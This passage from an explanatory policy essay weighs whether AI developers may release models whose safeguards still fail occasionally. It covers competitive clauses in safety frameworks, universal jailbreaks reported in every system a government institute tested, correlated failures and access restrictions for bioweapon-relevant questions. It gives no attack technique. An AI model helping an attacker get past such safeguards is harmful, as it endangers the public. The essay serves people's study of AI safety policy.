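This gives developers a reason to relax their safeguards when a competitor's are weak, and it could lead companies to weaken theirs one after another. OpenAI's 2025 framework allowed the company to lower its requirements if another developer released a comparably dangerous model without comparable safeguards, but only if the change did not meaningfully increase the overall risk. OpenAI would also have to announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the competitor's.

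Anthropic has also changed its policy because of competitors. Under earlier versions, it aimed to keep the risk from its own models at an acceptable level, and GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* says the company had promised to pause if it couldn't put adequate protections in place. The current policy separates what Anthropic plans to do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The company argues that if careful developers paused while others continued, the ones with the weakest protections would set the pace.

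### Whether a low rate is low enough

The case for releasing a model with a low residual rate is that imperfect safeguards can still stop most attackers, and measurements show that some safeguards are improving. Adam Gleave, the head of FAR.AI, has studied attacks on AI systems for a decade and was until recently fairly pessimistic about defences against this kind of misuse, according to The Cognitive Revolution. His organisation now describes the weaknesses it found as fixable. Withholding a model also deprives legitimate users of its help, while attackers can still turn to weaker models.

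For mass-casualty weapons, however, there is a serious argument that any failure an attacker can realistically find is unacceptable. A 1 in 1,000 chance each year of an attack that kills a million people amounts to an average of 1,000 deaths a year. A model's medical benefits might outweigh that average, but nobody can reverse an attack once it happens. Nobody can confirm from experience that the chance is that low either, because by the 3/n rule it would take about 3,000 years without an attack to show with 95% confidence that the annual chance is below 1 in 1,000. The estimate has to come from the chain of uncertain inputs.

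Failures may also be correlated. The safety case treats attempts as independent, but one published universal jailbreak could help every attacker at once. A low average rate from before the jailbreak was published would then be a poor guide to the risk in the following week.

A rule against releasing any model that users can get to answer a harmful request would have kept every system the UK AI Security Institute had tested by December 2025 off the market, because its experts found universal jailbreaks in each. But a developer can apply the rule only to the most dangerous subjects. Anthropic came close to this when it launched Claude Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked, which made the model less useful to legitimate biologists. Developers can also limit the riskiest capabilities to people whose identity and purpose they have checked.

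Much of the disagreement depends on how many answers an attacker needs. If an attack takes months of help, a measured rate can support release, because most attackers will give up and the developer has time to respond to a new jailbreak. If one or two answers are enough, that reasoning fails. Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that their kind of safety case is hard to make for harms that take only a few requests. Restricting who can get the answers is easier to defend in those cases than relying on a low failure rate.
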